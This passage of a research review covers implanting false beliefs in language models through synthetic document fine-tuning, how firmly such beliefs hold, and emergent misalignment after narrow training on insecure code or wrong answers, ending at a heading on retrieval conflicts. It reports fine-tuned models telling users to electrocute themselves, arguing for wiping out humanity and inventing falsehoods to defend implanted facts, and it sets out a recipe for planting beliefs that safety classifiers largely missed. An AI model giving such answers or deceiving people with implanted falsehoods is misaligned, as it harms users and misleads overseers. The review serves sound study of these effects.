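A knowledge edit usually inserts one statement, and the model often fails to draw the conclusions that should follow from it. Synthetic document fine-tuning inserts the statement along with those conclusions by training the model on generated documents written as if the statement were true. Rowan Wang and colleagues described the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues then tested how firmly models hold the resulting beliefs.

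One of their false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To implant it, they took four steps:

1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then thought of specific documents, wrote them and revised them.
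3. They put a short tag in front of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. They fine-tuned a model to predict the text of the mixture, which contained 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 web pages.

The first step makes the falsehood coherent, which is the kind of error that Krestnikov's models couldn't tell from the truth. The third step limits how far it spreads. Without the tag and the web pages, the models too readily brought up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject also biases a model's internal activity so strongly that an investigator can work out the subject.

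### From cake recipes to maintenance budgets

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared their method with stating the false fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions, and with AlphaEdit, for which they broke the description of the false world into single-sentence edits.

The researchers then gave the models tasks that depended on the false fact but didn't mention it. For the cake fact, the models had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on oven temperature because heat affects how long ovens last. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear answers.

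Models that had learned the fact from documents or from the prompt generally used it in all three kinds of task, though less reliably when it was absurd. The edited models did poorly, because an edit often worked for one consequence of the fact but not the others. False beliefs about gravity even affected a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

These tasks all depend on the false fact, so we should expect wrong answers. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model that learns a new planet was discovered in 2025 and might then also expect new astronomy textbooks in 2026.

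Implanted information doesn't always reach this far. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed their attitudes on directly related questions but not their behaviour on practical tasks or loosely related questions. The difference may be that code for an oven has to contain a temperature, whereas few tasks require a model to take a position on factory farming.

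### Beliefs that survive an argument

How firmly an implanted belief holds depends on what it contradicts. Slocum and colleagues sorted their false facts into four groups, using the date at which the model's original training data ended:

| Group | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
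| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had the fact only in their prompt often gave it up, while models that had learned it from documents usually kept it and often tried to persuade the other model by citing details from a world where it was true.

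The egregious group was the exception. The model that had learned an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that included the law, it correctly identified the law as false. This resembles Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway, because both the true and false versions were available and the question determined which one the model used.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. The extra reasoning had almost no effect, and the model rarely reversed its position partway through. When the false fact was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the model noted that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Longer reasoning can correct a mistake in inference, but here the model was reasoning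 from a false fact and from false reasons that supported it.

Models can also invent reasons to keep a false fact when evidence contradicts it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger trained models to accept any fact that appears inside a particular tag in the prompt. One such model received the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. A question then pointed out that Apple's own history page gives Cupertino and 1976. The model explained the conflict with another falsehood, that Apple had rebranded its Cupertino offices as a headquarters in 2006. The planner similarly kept its trusted bridge record and blamed the van's speed.

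### Does the model "know" the fact is false?

A model could act on a claim while still representing it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. For most of them, the probe classed the false version as true and the true version as false. It did the same when models were given the false fact only in the prompt, but those models abandoned it under pressure, so this result doesn't show that a belief is firm.

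In a stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they hadn't trained it. They built each probe to separate true from false using 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those set after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it.

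Even a successful probe may detect something other than disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and one of the probes seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was.

### From seven answers to one card

Tian and Rizoiu trained their models on short, repetitive sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", not on varied documents. That may be one reason the false capitals affected decisions so unevenly, since Slocum and colleagues found that variety was a main cause of wide generalisation.

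In the game, each of the eight city cards has its own pattern of seven yes-or-no answers. Question 1 names the four cities with "yes" in the first position and asks whether the capital is among them, question 2 does the same for the second position, and so on. The model sees only the questions. The program then picks the card whose pattern matches the most answers. Three of the cards might look like this:

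| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rome | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Model's answers | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Any two cards differ in exactly four places. The Paris and Berlin cards differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6, so only the model's answers to these questions can distinguish the two. Berlin beats Paris if the model gives Berlin's answer to at least three of the four. If it gives Berlin's answer to two, the result depends on the strength of the answers.

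This rule explains much of the difference between the answers and the choices. The smallest model leaned towards the false capital 42.4% of the time on a single question of this kind. If its four answers were independent, it would give at least three false ones with a probability of

$$4(0.424)^3(0.576)+(0.424)^4\approx 0.21$$

and in fact the program picked the false capital 21.3% of the time. For a model with truthful training that leans the wrong way 28% of the time, the formula gives 7%, and the actual figure was 6.9%. Such close agreement is partly luck, because the formula ignores ties and the other six cards.

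### Errors on a third card

False training also lowered the game's overall accuracy in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points compared with truthful training. Picks of the false capital account for only part of that:

| Model | Rise in picks of the false capital | Fall in accuracy | Rise in other wrong picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.4 | 22.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
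| Gemma-2-9B | 10.3 | 26.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

The example with Paris and Berlin shows one way this can happen. Each answer in the bottom row is right for Paris or Berlin, and the row as a whole matches each city in five places. But it also matches Rome in five places, so the program may pick Rome, even though nothing the model learned supports that answer.

In the smallest model, most of the extra errors seem to come from such mixtures. Its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions where the true and false capitals lead to different answers, but rose slightly, from 73.1% to 76.2%, on questions where they lead to the same answer. An investigator who saw only the answers where the model picked Rome might have concluded that it was broadly impaired, when it had been inconsistent about a single fact.

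Gemma-2-9B was different. In a separate run with fewer repetitions of each false sentence, its accuracy was lower than after truthful training, at 73.7% instead of 86.8% on the separating questions and 70.2% instead of 89.3% on the others. The drop on the others counts as broad impairment, and further training alone can't explain it because the truthfully trained model also had further training. However, this result comes from one run on a single type of question.

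### Passing the recall test

A model can also pass a recall test and still make worse decisions after false training. When Tian and Rizoiu halved the number of false sentences, two small models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the smaller model, false training changed a right choice into the false capital in 63 games, and 26 of those games came from these 15 cases. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only 3 games on average.

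The recall test missed the change because it recorded only which capital was more probable. Before training, the smaller model gave the true capital about 100 million times the probability of the false one, measured per token. After training, the ratio was about 1.2, which still counted as a pass.

Whether a false fact affects a model's answer can depend on whether the model states that fact before answering. One model had learned that the capital of Chile is Berlin. It gave the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency used in Chile's capital, but when asked to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 such questions to three falsely trained models, the false capital's currency or continent came up 63 times when the models named the capital first and once when they didn't. Stating an intermediate step usually helps a model reason, but here it introduced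 errors. The effect may be less general than it appears, because only four of the questions, all put to one model, met Tian and Rizoiu's conditions for a fair comparison.

### Correction did more damage than the falsehood

False facts don't seem to fade when a model trains on something else. In one study, further training on geography that left out the affected countries raised the number of answers beginning with a false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165.

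Training on the true capitals restored recall, but the falsely trained models then did slightly worse than chance in the game. The correction caused most of this loss, since the three models scored 81–94% before it and 7–17% afterwards. The same corrective training left the controls at 83–95%, so it was harmful only when it followed the false training.

In 825 games after the correction, the program picked the false capital only 25 times. In 696 games, the model preferred the true capital in all five recall tests, but the program still picked the wrong card. The models answered "true" to 50.1% of questions when that was right and 49.0% when it was wrong, so their answers contained almost no information about the capital.

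Tian and Rizoiu don't identify the mechanism. In this experiment, each country's false capital was another country's true one, so both rounds of training reassigned the same eleven cities. That may have disrupted what the model knew about the cities themselves. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the truthfully trained controls also did badly after correction, so there was no usable baseline.

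When the false sentences had appeared alongside the true ones, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%, but the corrected models still held the true capital less securely than the controls. When told to answer as if the false capital were right, they did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the controls. In a small trial, one corrected model could still use a correct fact supplied in the prompt. Stating the true capital raised its score from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44.

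### What the falsehood cost on an examination

Judging by the matched controls, the falsehood caused only 0.31 points of the 4.39-point fall on MMLU. That figure comes from one pair of models answering without worked examples. With five worked examples in the prompt, the falsely trained model scored the same as the original model but 1.16 points below its control, a larger gap than the choice of questions would explain, so comparing it only with the original would have hidden a loss.

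Two more pairs, trained in the same way from different random starting points, gave a loss of 0.35 points and a gain of 10.4. In the pair with the gain, the truthfully trained control had dropped to 61%, against 77% for the original model, so the result doesn't show that false capitals improve a model. With the falsehood about the spleen, the two models in each of the three pairs differed by less than a quarter of a point. Differences between training runs can therefore be much larger than any effect of falsehood on these scores.

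Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and two of those ask where it is. The model trained on the false location answered both correctly, although it gave the false location in all 12 tests written to check for it.

### The number fades and the story stays

The false capitals were single invented facts, but Tian and Rizoiu also tested misinformation that had actually circulated, about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In January 2020, the New South Wales police reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

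They trained a small model on the posts, and others on corrected versions or neutral text. The false posts made up less than 2% of the training text. They ran each kind of training three times and gave each resulting model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings, only two of which mentioned arson or deliberate lighting. The models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for those trained on corrected posts and 1 for those on neutral text.

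Only seven of the 15 false answers contained the false number, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

To separate the number from the story, Tian and Rizoiu then wrote versions of the posts that varied one at a time. The table gives the percentage of answers, out of 12 for each version:

| Number in the posts | Wording in the posts | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
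|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arson arrests | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arson arrests | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models learned the arson story from the wording, regardless of the number that came with it. Models trained on the arrest wording never described anyone as charged, while the others did in at least half their answers. Psychologists have similarly found that people tend to remember the gist of what they read longer than exact details such as figures.

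The model also gave the exact false number less often as training went on, while decisions based on its answers got worse. Tian and Rizoiu asked for the number of people charged and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true number, 24, exceeds neither. Between an early and a late point in training, answers of 183, the false number, fell from 22 to 3 out of 48. Wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because many answers had changed to 133, which also exceeds both thresholds.

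The false posts caused only part of that rise. Models trained on neutral text also drifted towards 133, and their wrong results rose from 55 to 68. At the end, even the models trained on corrected posts gave 48 wrong results, and no model reported 24.

### Orrenite and olivine

Telling olivine, a real mineral, from orrenite, an invented one, doesn't require correct information about unrelated subjects such as the founding of Netflix. If a model lost this ability after training on one false fact about Netflix, the impairment would be broad.

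Peter Nutter and colleagues devised a test for this in *Grafting* (2026), a study of transferring beliefs from one version of a model to another. It asks whether a thing is real or fictional, begins the answer with "It is", and compares the probabilities of the next word:

$$p=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real})+P(\text{fictional})}$$

Sutradhar and Roger used 24 invented things, each matched with a real one of the same kind. The average p for the real things minus the average for the invented ones gives a score, where 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none. They applied the test to 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, after training each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact:

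| | Average p, real things | Average p, invented things | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The trained models became much more willing to accept invented things as real, but they didn't begin to doubt real ones. Well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, was much less affected, with its average p rising only from 0.002 to 0.063. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within the noise, so those tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

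The documents describe false things confidently, and generated documents of this kind are often full of invented names, theorems and experts. Training on thousands of them may have taught the model that an unfamiliar name probably refers to something real. If so, documents about obscure but real things might have a similar effect. Sutradhar and Roger did not include such documents as a control, so their result shows harm from this kind of training without showing that falsehood caused it.

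The models trained to accept facts inside a tag scored 0.842, much closer to the original, even though they had seen documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them false. Each document came with its fact stated in the prompt, so the models could have treated the false fact as applying only to that prompt. Their training also included some true facts and ordinary questions. Either difference could explain the better score.

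Models trained on one false fact still recognise many other falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates a model's internal state, partway through its processing, into the ten words most strongly associated with it. They then counted how many of the ten were words such as "wrong" and "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words as it finished reading a false fact. Models trained on one false fact averaged 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for the false facts that other models were trained on.

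## When does learning something false change conduct on unrelated matters?

Teaching a model the false belief that orrenite is a real mineral doesn't make it treat anyone badly, but some other training does. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. When asked about other matters, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity, though the fine-tuning data contained nothing like this.

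Emergent misalignment is harmful or deceptive conduct on unrelated questions after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A model trained on insecure code showed it, but two control models didn't. One control was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the assistant gave the insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

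### How researchers judge an answer

In the usual test, a model answers eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, many times each. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude gibberish from a damaged model.

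The percentages depend heavily on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley's team picked the eight questions afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour. On those questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The judge is also imperfect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, marked 200 answers by hand, and their marks correlated at only 0.60 with the judge's.

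In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add that a single rate of bad conduct can mix misalignment with lost ability. They measured eight kinds of bad conduct separately and found that models with nearly the same overall rate behaved quite differently. Such rates are useful for comparing models on the same test, but a rate of 30% doesn't show how dangerous a model is.

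### From harmful answers to wrong ones

Insecure code can harm whoever runs it, so Betley's result doesn't show whether falsehood alone is enough to change conduct on unrelated matters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including mathematics and science. It became misaligned in every case, but not when trained on correct answers. Runjin Chen and colleagues found in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made models more likely to give evil answers.

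Training on wrong trivia answers can also change a model's conduct on unrelated matters. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 confident wrong answers, each paired with an instruction to get trivia wrong and handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. When given that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 12% of the time, or about 22% if another model had written the wrong answers. None of the eight is a trivia question, so these answers went against the instruction.

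### Five levels of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether the effect grows with how wrong the answers are. They used arithmetic problems, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. In each subject, a model wrote wrong answers and then rewrote them three times, making them worse each time. Another model rated every answer for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. These examples are for two questions whose right answers are 108 and Paris:

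| Level | Arithmetic problem | Where is the Eiffel Tower? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | 324 | London |
| 5 | 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

The scale is rough. London is no more wrong than Madrid, and 240 is closer to 108 than 324 is, although the calculation behind it was worse.

They then fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3.6-27B on each level of wrong answers, and others on correct answers. For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The models mostly kept their general ability. MMLU scores fell modestly after training on some of the trivia, and instruction-following got somewhat worse after training on the cooking questions, but these losses didn't rise steadily with the level of wrongness as misalignment did.

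The researchers had also measured how much probability the original model gave to answers at each level. The lower the probability, the more misaligned the model became after learning those answers. The correlation was above 0.8 in every subject on Betley's questions, and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Answers that a model strongly disbelieves also tend to be absurd, and this experiment can't separate the two. In a further complication, Wang and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on cartoonishly wrong advice. They classed absurd answers as incoherent, which may explain part of the difference, because models trained on the cartoonish advice gave more of those answers.

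Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used Chen's persona vectors to see which traits had changed. A persona vector is the average of a model's internal activity when it shows a trait, minus the average when it doesn't (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Researchers can measure how far training has moved a model along the direction of this vector. Of eight traits, dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism changed the most, and they changed more as the training answers got worse.

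### One false fact at a time

Developers are unlikely to train a model on thousands of absurd answers by accident, but they do update single facts. An update that contradicts what a model has learned is false relative to the model's stored knowledge, even when the update is true.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore changed one fact at a time. They began with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly held. For each fact, they wrote 120 questions, some about the fact itself and others that only touched on it, such as a request to plan a weekend in Paris for someone living in London. A model answered the questions under one of three instructions, which for Brexit ran roughly as follows:

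| Version | Instruction to the model that wrote the answers |
|---|---|
| True | Leave won the 2016 referendum, and you have no doubt about it |
| Instructed-false | Answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never admit that this is false |
| Immersive-false | Remain won, this is what followed, and you know it to be true |

The researchers removed the instruction before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers. Any difference between the effects of the two false versions therefore had to come from the answers.

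After training, every model asserted the false fact. A probe then measured how far the model still represented the true version as truer:

$$\text{surviving belief}=\frac{\text{mean score of true statements}-\text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}$$

A value near or below zero means that the false fact has taken the true one's place.

Models trained on the true versions gave no more misaligned answers than the original model. Among those trained on the instructed-false versions, misalignment rose with surviving belief; the correlation was 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on AISI's. The models that learned a fact from immersive answers mostly came to believe it, and they were less misaligned than their instructed counterparts for 11 of the 12 facts. The exception was the fact about mitochondria, for which the two were equally misaligned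 on AISI's questions. If neither version were more harmful, a result at least this lopsided in favor of the immersive version would occur about 0.3% of the time.

Loss of knowledge doesn't explain the misalignment. For the two facts the researchers checked, Brexit and Germany's cannabis law, MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original model's. But the models trained on the instructed-false versions scored 5 to 8 points lower than the controls on instruction following.

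Screening the data before training would have given little warning. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false version, and GPT-4o, asked to mark them for harm, flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged more than three quarters of an openly harmful set of medical advice. The false versions scored higher than the true ones on persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but the instructed and immersive versions scored about the same as each other. A classifier that counted words could tell those two apart 89% of the time, but only 60% on a fact it hadn't seen, so it had mostly learned wording specific to each fact.

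### Does the harm come from asserting what the model disbelieves?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think so. In their account, a model becomes misaligned because it keeps representing the truth while stating the opposite.

A correlation over 12 facts is limited evidence for this. The correlation of 0.96 is unlikely to be chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.99. The interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be much weaker. The higher figure also seems to leave out Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. One exception doesn't refute a trend, but with so few points, excluding one can noticeably change the correlation.

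Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that surviving belief causes the harm, because the facts differ in other ways. The gap between the instructed and immersive versions was widest for textbook facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and close to zero for recent news such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. Textbook facts appear in far more documents and are connected to more of a model's stored knowledge. Denying them is also more absurd and may require larger changes to the weights. Any of these differences could increase both surviving belief and misalignment.

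Comparing two versions of the same fact avoids that problem, so it is better evidence. But it shows that belief isn't the whole explanation, because models trained on immersive answers were less misaligned than those trained on instructed ones at the same level of surviving belief.

The two experiments also found opposite relationships between misalignment and how strongly the probe favoured the truth. When the researchers trained models on whole sets of wrong answers, misalignment rose as the answers got worse, while the probe distinguished truth from falsehood less well. With single facts, misalignment rose as the probe favoured the truth more strongly. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call both cases internal inconsistency, but in the first the probe conflicts with the model's multiple-choice answers, which still favoured the truth, and in the second it conflicts with what the model writes.

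Another experiment suggests that dishonesty accounts for only part of the misalignment, at least after training on harmful advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering its internal activity towards honesty made it more honest than the original model on a standard test, but it still gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time with one steering method and 20.8% with another.

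The most direct test would be to train a model on falsehoods about things it never knew. The falsehoods would contradict no true belief it held, so it shouldn't become misaligned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had suitable facts among the eight they set aside, but they didn't run this test. They also didn't try synthetic document fine-tuning, which can implant beliefs deeply and should therefore do less harm on their account.

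### A dishonest character

Another explanation is that the model infers what kind of speaker would give such answers and then speaks as that character everywhere. This predicts the same gradient without any inner conflict. Suppose a liar is 10 times as likely as an honest speaker to answer 110 instead of 108, and 1,000 times as likely to put the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico. If the odds that the speaker is honest start at 1,000 to 1, then by Bayes's rule the first answer alone lowers them to 100 to 1, while the second alone lowers them to even odds. An honest inhabitant of a world where Remain won would write a coherent account of that world, so such an account gives little evidence that the speaker is a liar.

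Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that a character is involved. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each active on a particular kind of text. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the models trained on wrong answers. Several other important features were related to sarcasm, which makes sense if the model treated some of the wrong answers as jokes. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four other models and traced them to web text about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

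Li and colleagues dispute that the change is a wholesale switch to an evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the centre of the training examples in the original model's internal representations. Models gave more evil answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When Li and colleagues instead told models to be evil, distance had no consistent effect. The side effects of a ROME edit also depend on similarity in the model's internal representations.

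That is evidence against a character that is the same in every conversation, but it doesn't rule out one that appears mainly in contexts like the training examples, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results.

Experiments could separate the first two explanations by varying who seems to be speaking and whether the model knows the truth:

| Training answers | If the cause is asserting what the model disbelieves | If the cause is a dishonest character |
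|---|---|---|
| Evident lies about things the model never knew | Little misalignment | Misalignment |
| Sincere mistakes about things the model knows well | Misalignment | Little misalignment |

The immersive answers come close to the second row, but they also changed what the model believed, so they don't settle the question.

### When a broad change is easier than a narrow one

Anna Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that training on bad answers about one subject affects a model's answers on others because general bad behavior is easier to learn. To give bad answers only about medicine, a model has to learn both to give them and to limit them to medicine. It doesn't have to learn that limit if it gives bad answers on every subject. Human beliefs may be held in separate fragments, which keep an error in one subject from affecting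 others, but fine-tuning changes weights that a model uses for many subjects. A model fine-tuned only on wrong answers may therefore learn to answer badly in general, and could give dangerous advice to someone who needs money fast.

The evidence for this is mixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well and was better aligned elsewhere. This supports Soligo's argument, though they may have missed such a solution.

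Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had on average learned 93% of the insecure coding task before misalignment appeared. If the broad change were easier in the sense of coming first, misalignment should have appeared before the models learned the task. Training could still eventually settle on the broad change as its solution.

Ease of learning also doesn't explain why instructed answers did more harm than immersive ones. It is best seen as explaining why a change spreads, so it is compatible with either of the other explanations, which concern what the change is. Domingues and colleagues note that supporters of each explanation have used different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test the explanations against each other.

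### Replications and remedies

Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment many times, mostly by training on harmful advice rather than single false facts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), 26.8% of answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice and 27.3% after dangerous sports advice.

Training on insecure code gives less consistent results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found strong effects in a much smaller model, so the kind of data probably matters as well as the size of the model. Li and colleagues found that examples written as code caused about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice.

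The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They couldn't stop GPT-4o's training partway, but a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of its misalignment.

Retraining on good answers seems to take even less work. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o by retraining it on 120 examples of secure code. However, in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly fast recovery in a smaller model, but found that their good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the fast recovery largely disappeared.

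In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after training on harmful advice. The original training of some had made them better behaved, but this gave them no protection.

Diluting the bad examples with good ones reduces misalignment on the usual test, but it can hide misalignment instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment only once 25% of the training answers were wrong for health advice, or 75% for code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions. When they asked for the answers as Python code, 22.3% were misaligned.

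They also trained the model on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

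## What if the error sits in a memory outside the model?

A language model can also use information stored outside its weights. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use both the passages and what it learned in training. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a calendar. In agent memory, the model writes the stored records itself. After each task, it may save a record of what it did or a short lesson drawn from it, and a program adds the records most similar to a later task to the prompt for that task.

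A retrieved passage sometimes contradicts what the model learned. If the model always follows such passages, it will repeat their errors, but it must sometimes follow them to benefit from retrieval.

### Early experiments with false passages

Models seemed hard to mislead in the first experiments, which used false passages made by swapping names. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which London replaces Washington as the capital of the USA. ChatGPT still answered Washington, perhaps because the passage went on to mention the Washington Monument. When Xie and colleagues instead had a model write a whole passage supporting the false answer, most models accepted it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models kept their own answer 47% of the time in a 2021 study with swapped names, but followed the fluent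 false passages 96% of the time. If the prompt also contained a passage that supported the model's own answer, the model tended to keep that answer.

A model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on a test that used only false ones. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore also included cases where the document was right and the model was wrong. It tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. GPT-4o replaced its own correct answer with the document's false one 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When only the document was right, both models adopted its answer about 90% of the time.

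Models were less likely to adopt answers that were far from their own. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of a sedating drug was 20 mg, but the reference document gave 30 mg, which it accepted. It also accepted 45 mg when the researchers altered the document, but went back to 20 mg when they changed the figure to 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Deferring to documents is often sensible. Suppose a model is right with probability p, a document is right with probability r, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the odds that the model is the one that is right are

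$$\frac{p\,(1-r)}{(1-p)\,r}$$

GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly without a document. If 95% of documents are right and one contradicts the model's answer, the odds are about 21 to 1 in favour of the document, so the model should follow it. But if the model is justifiably 99% confident of a fact, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of its own answer. A model therefore needs a reliable estimate of how likely each of its answers is to be right.

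Models are somewhat less likely to follow a document when they are more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues found that for every 10-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer, it followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. They then used a program to choose between GPT-4o's answers with and without the document. The program ranked each answer's probability among other answers given under the same condition, and compared the two ranks. This cut the rate of wrongly following the document from 30.4% to 10.7%, but raised the rate of wrongly keeping the model's own answer from 2.1% to 8.5%.

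Other research suggests that confidence may work differently. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Marjanović and colleagues found in 2024 that passages have less effect on facts on which a model's own knowledge conflicts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) explains that the 2024 study measured how far a passage shifted the model's whole range of answers. A model that already gives several different answers may have less room to shift, so the two results may not conflict.

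### Newer models still give up correct answers

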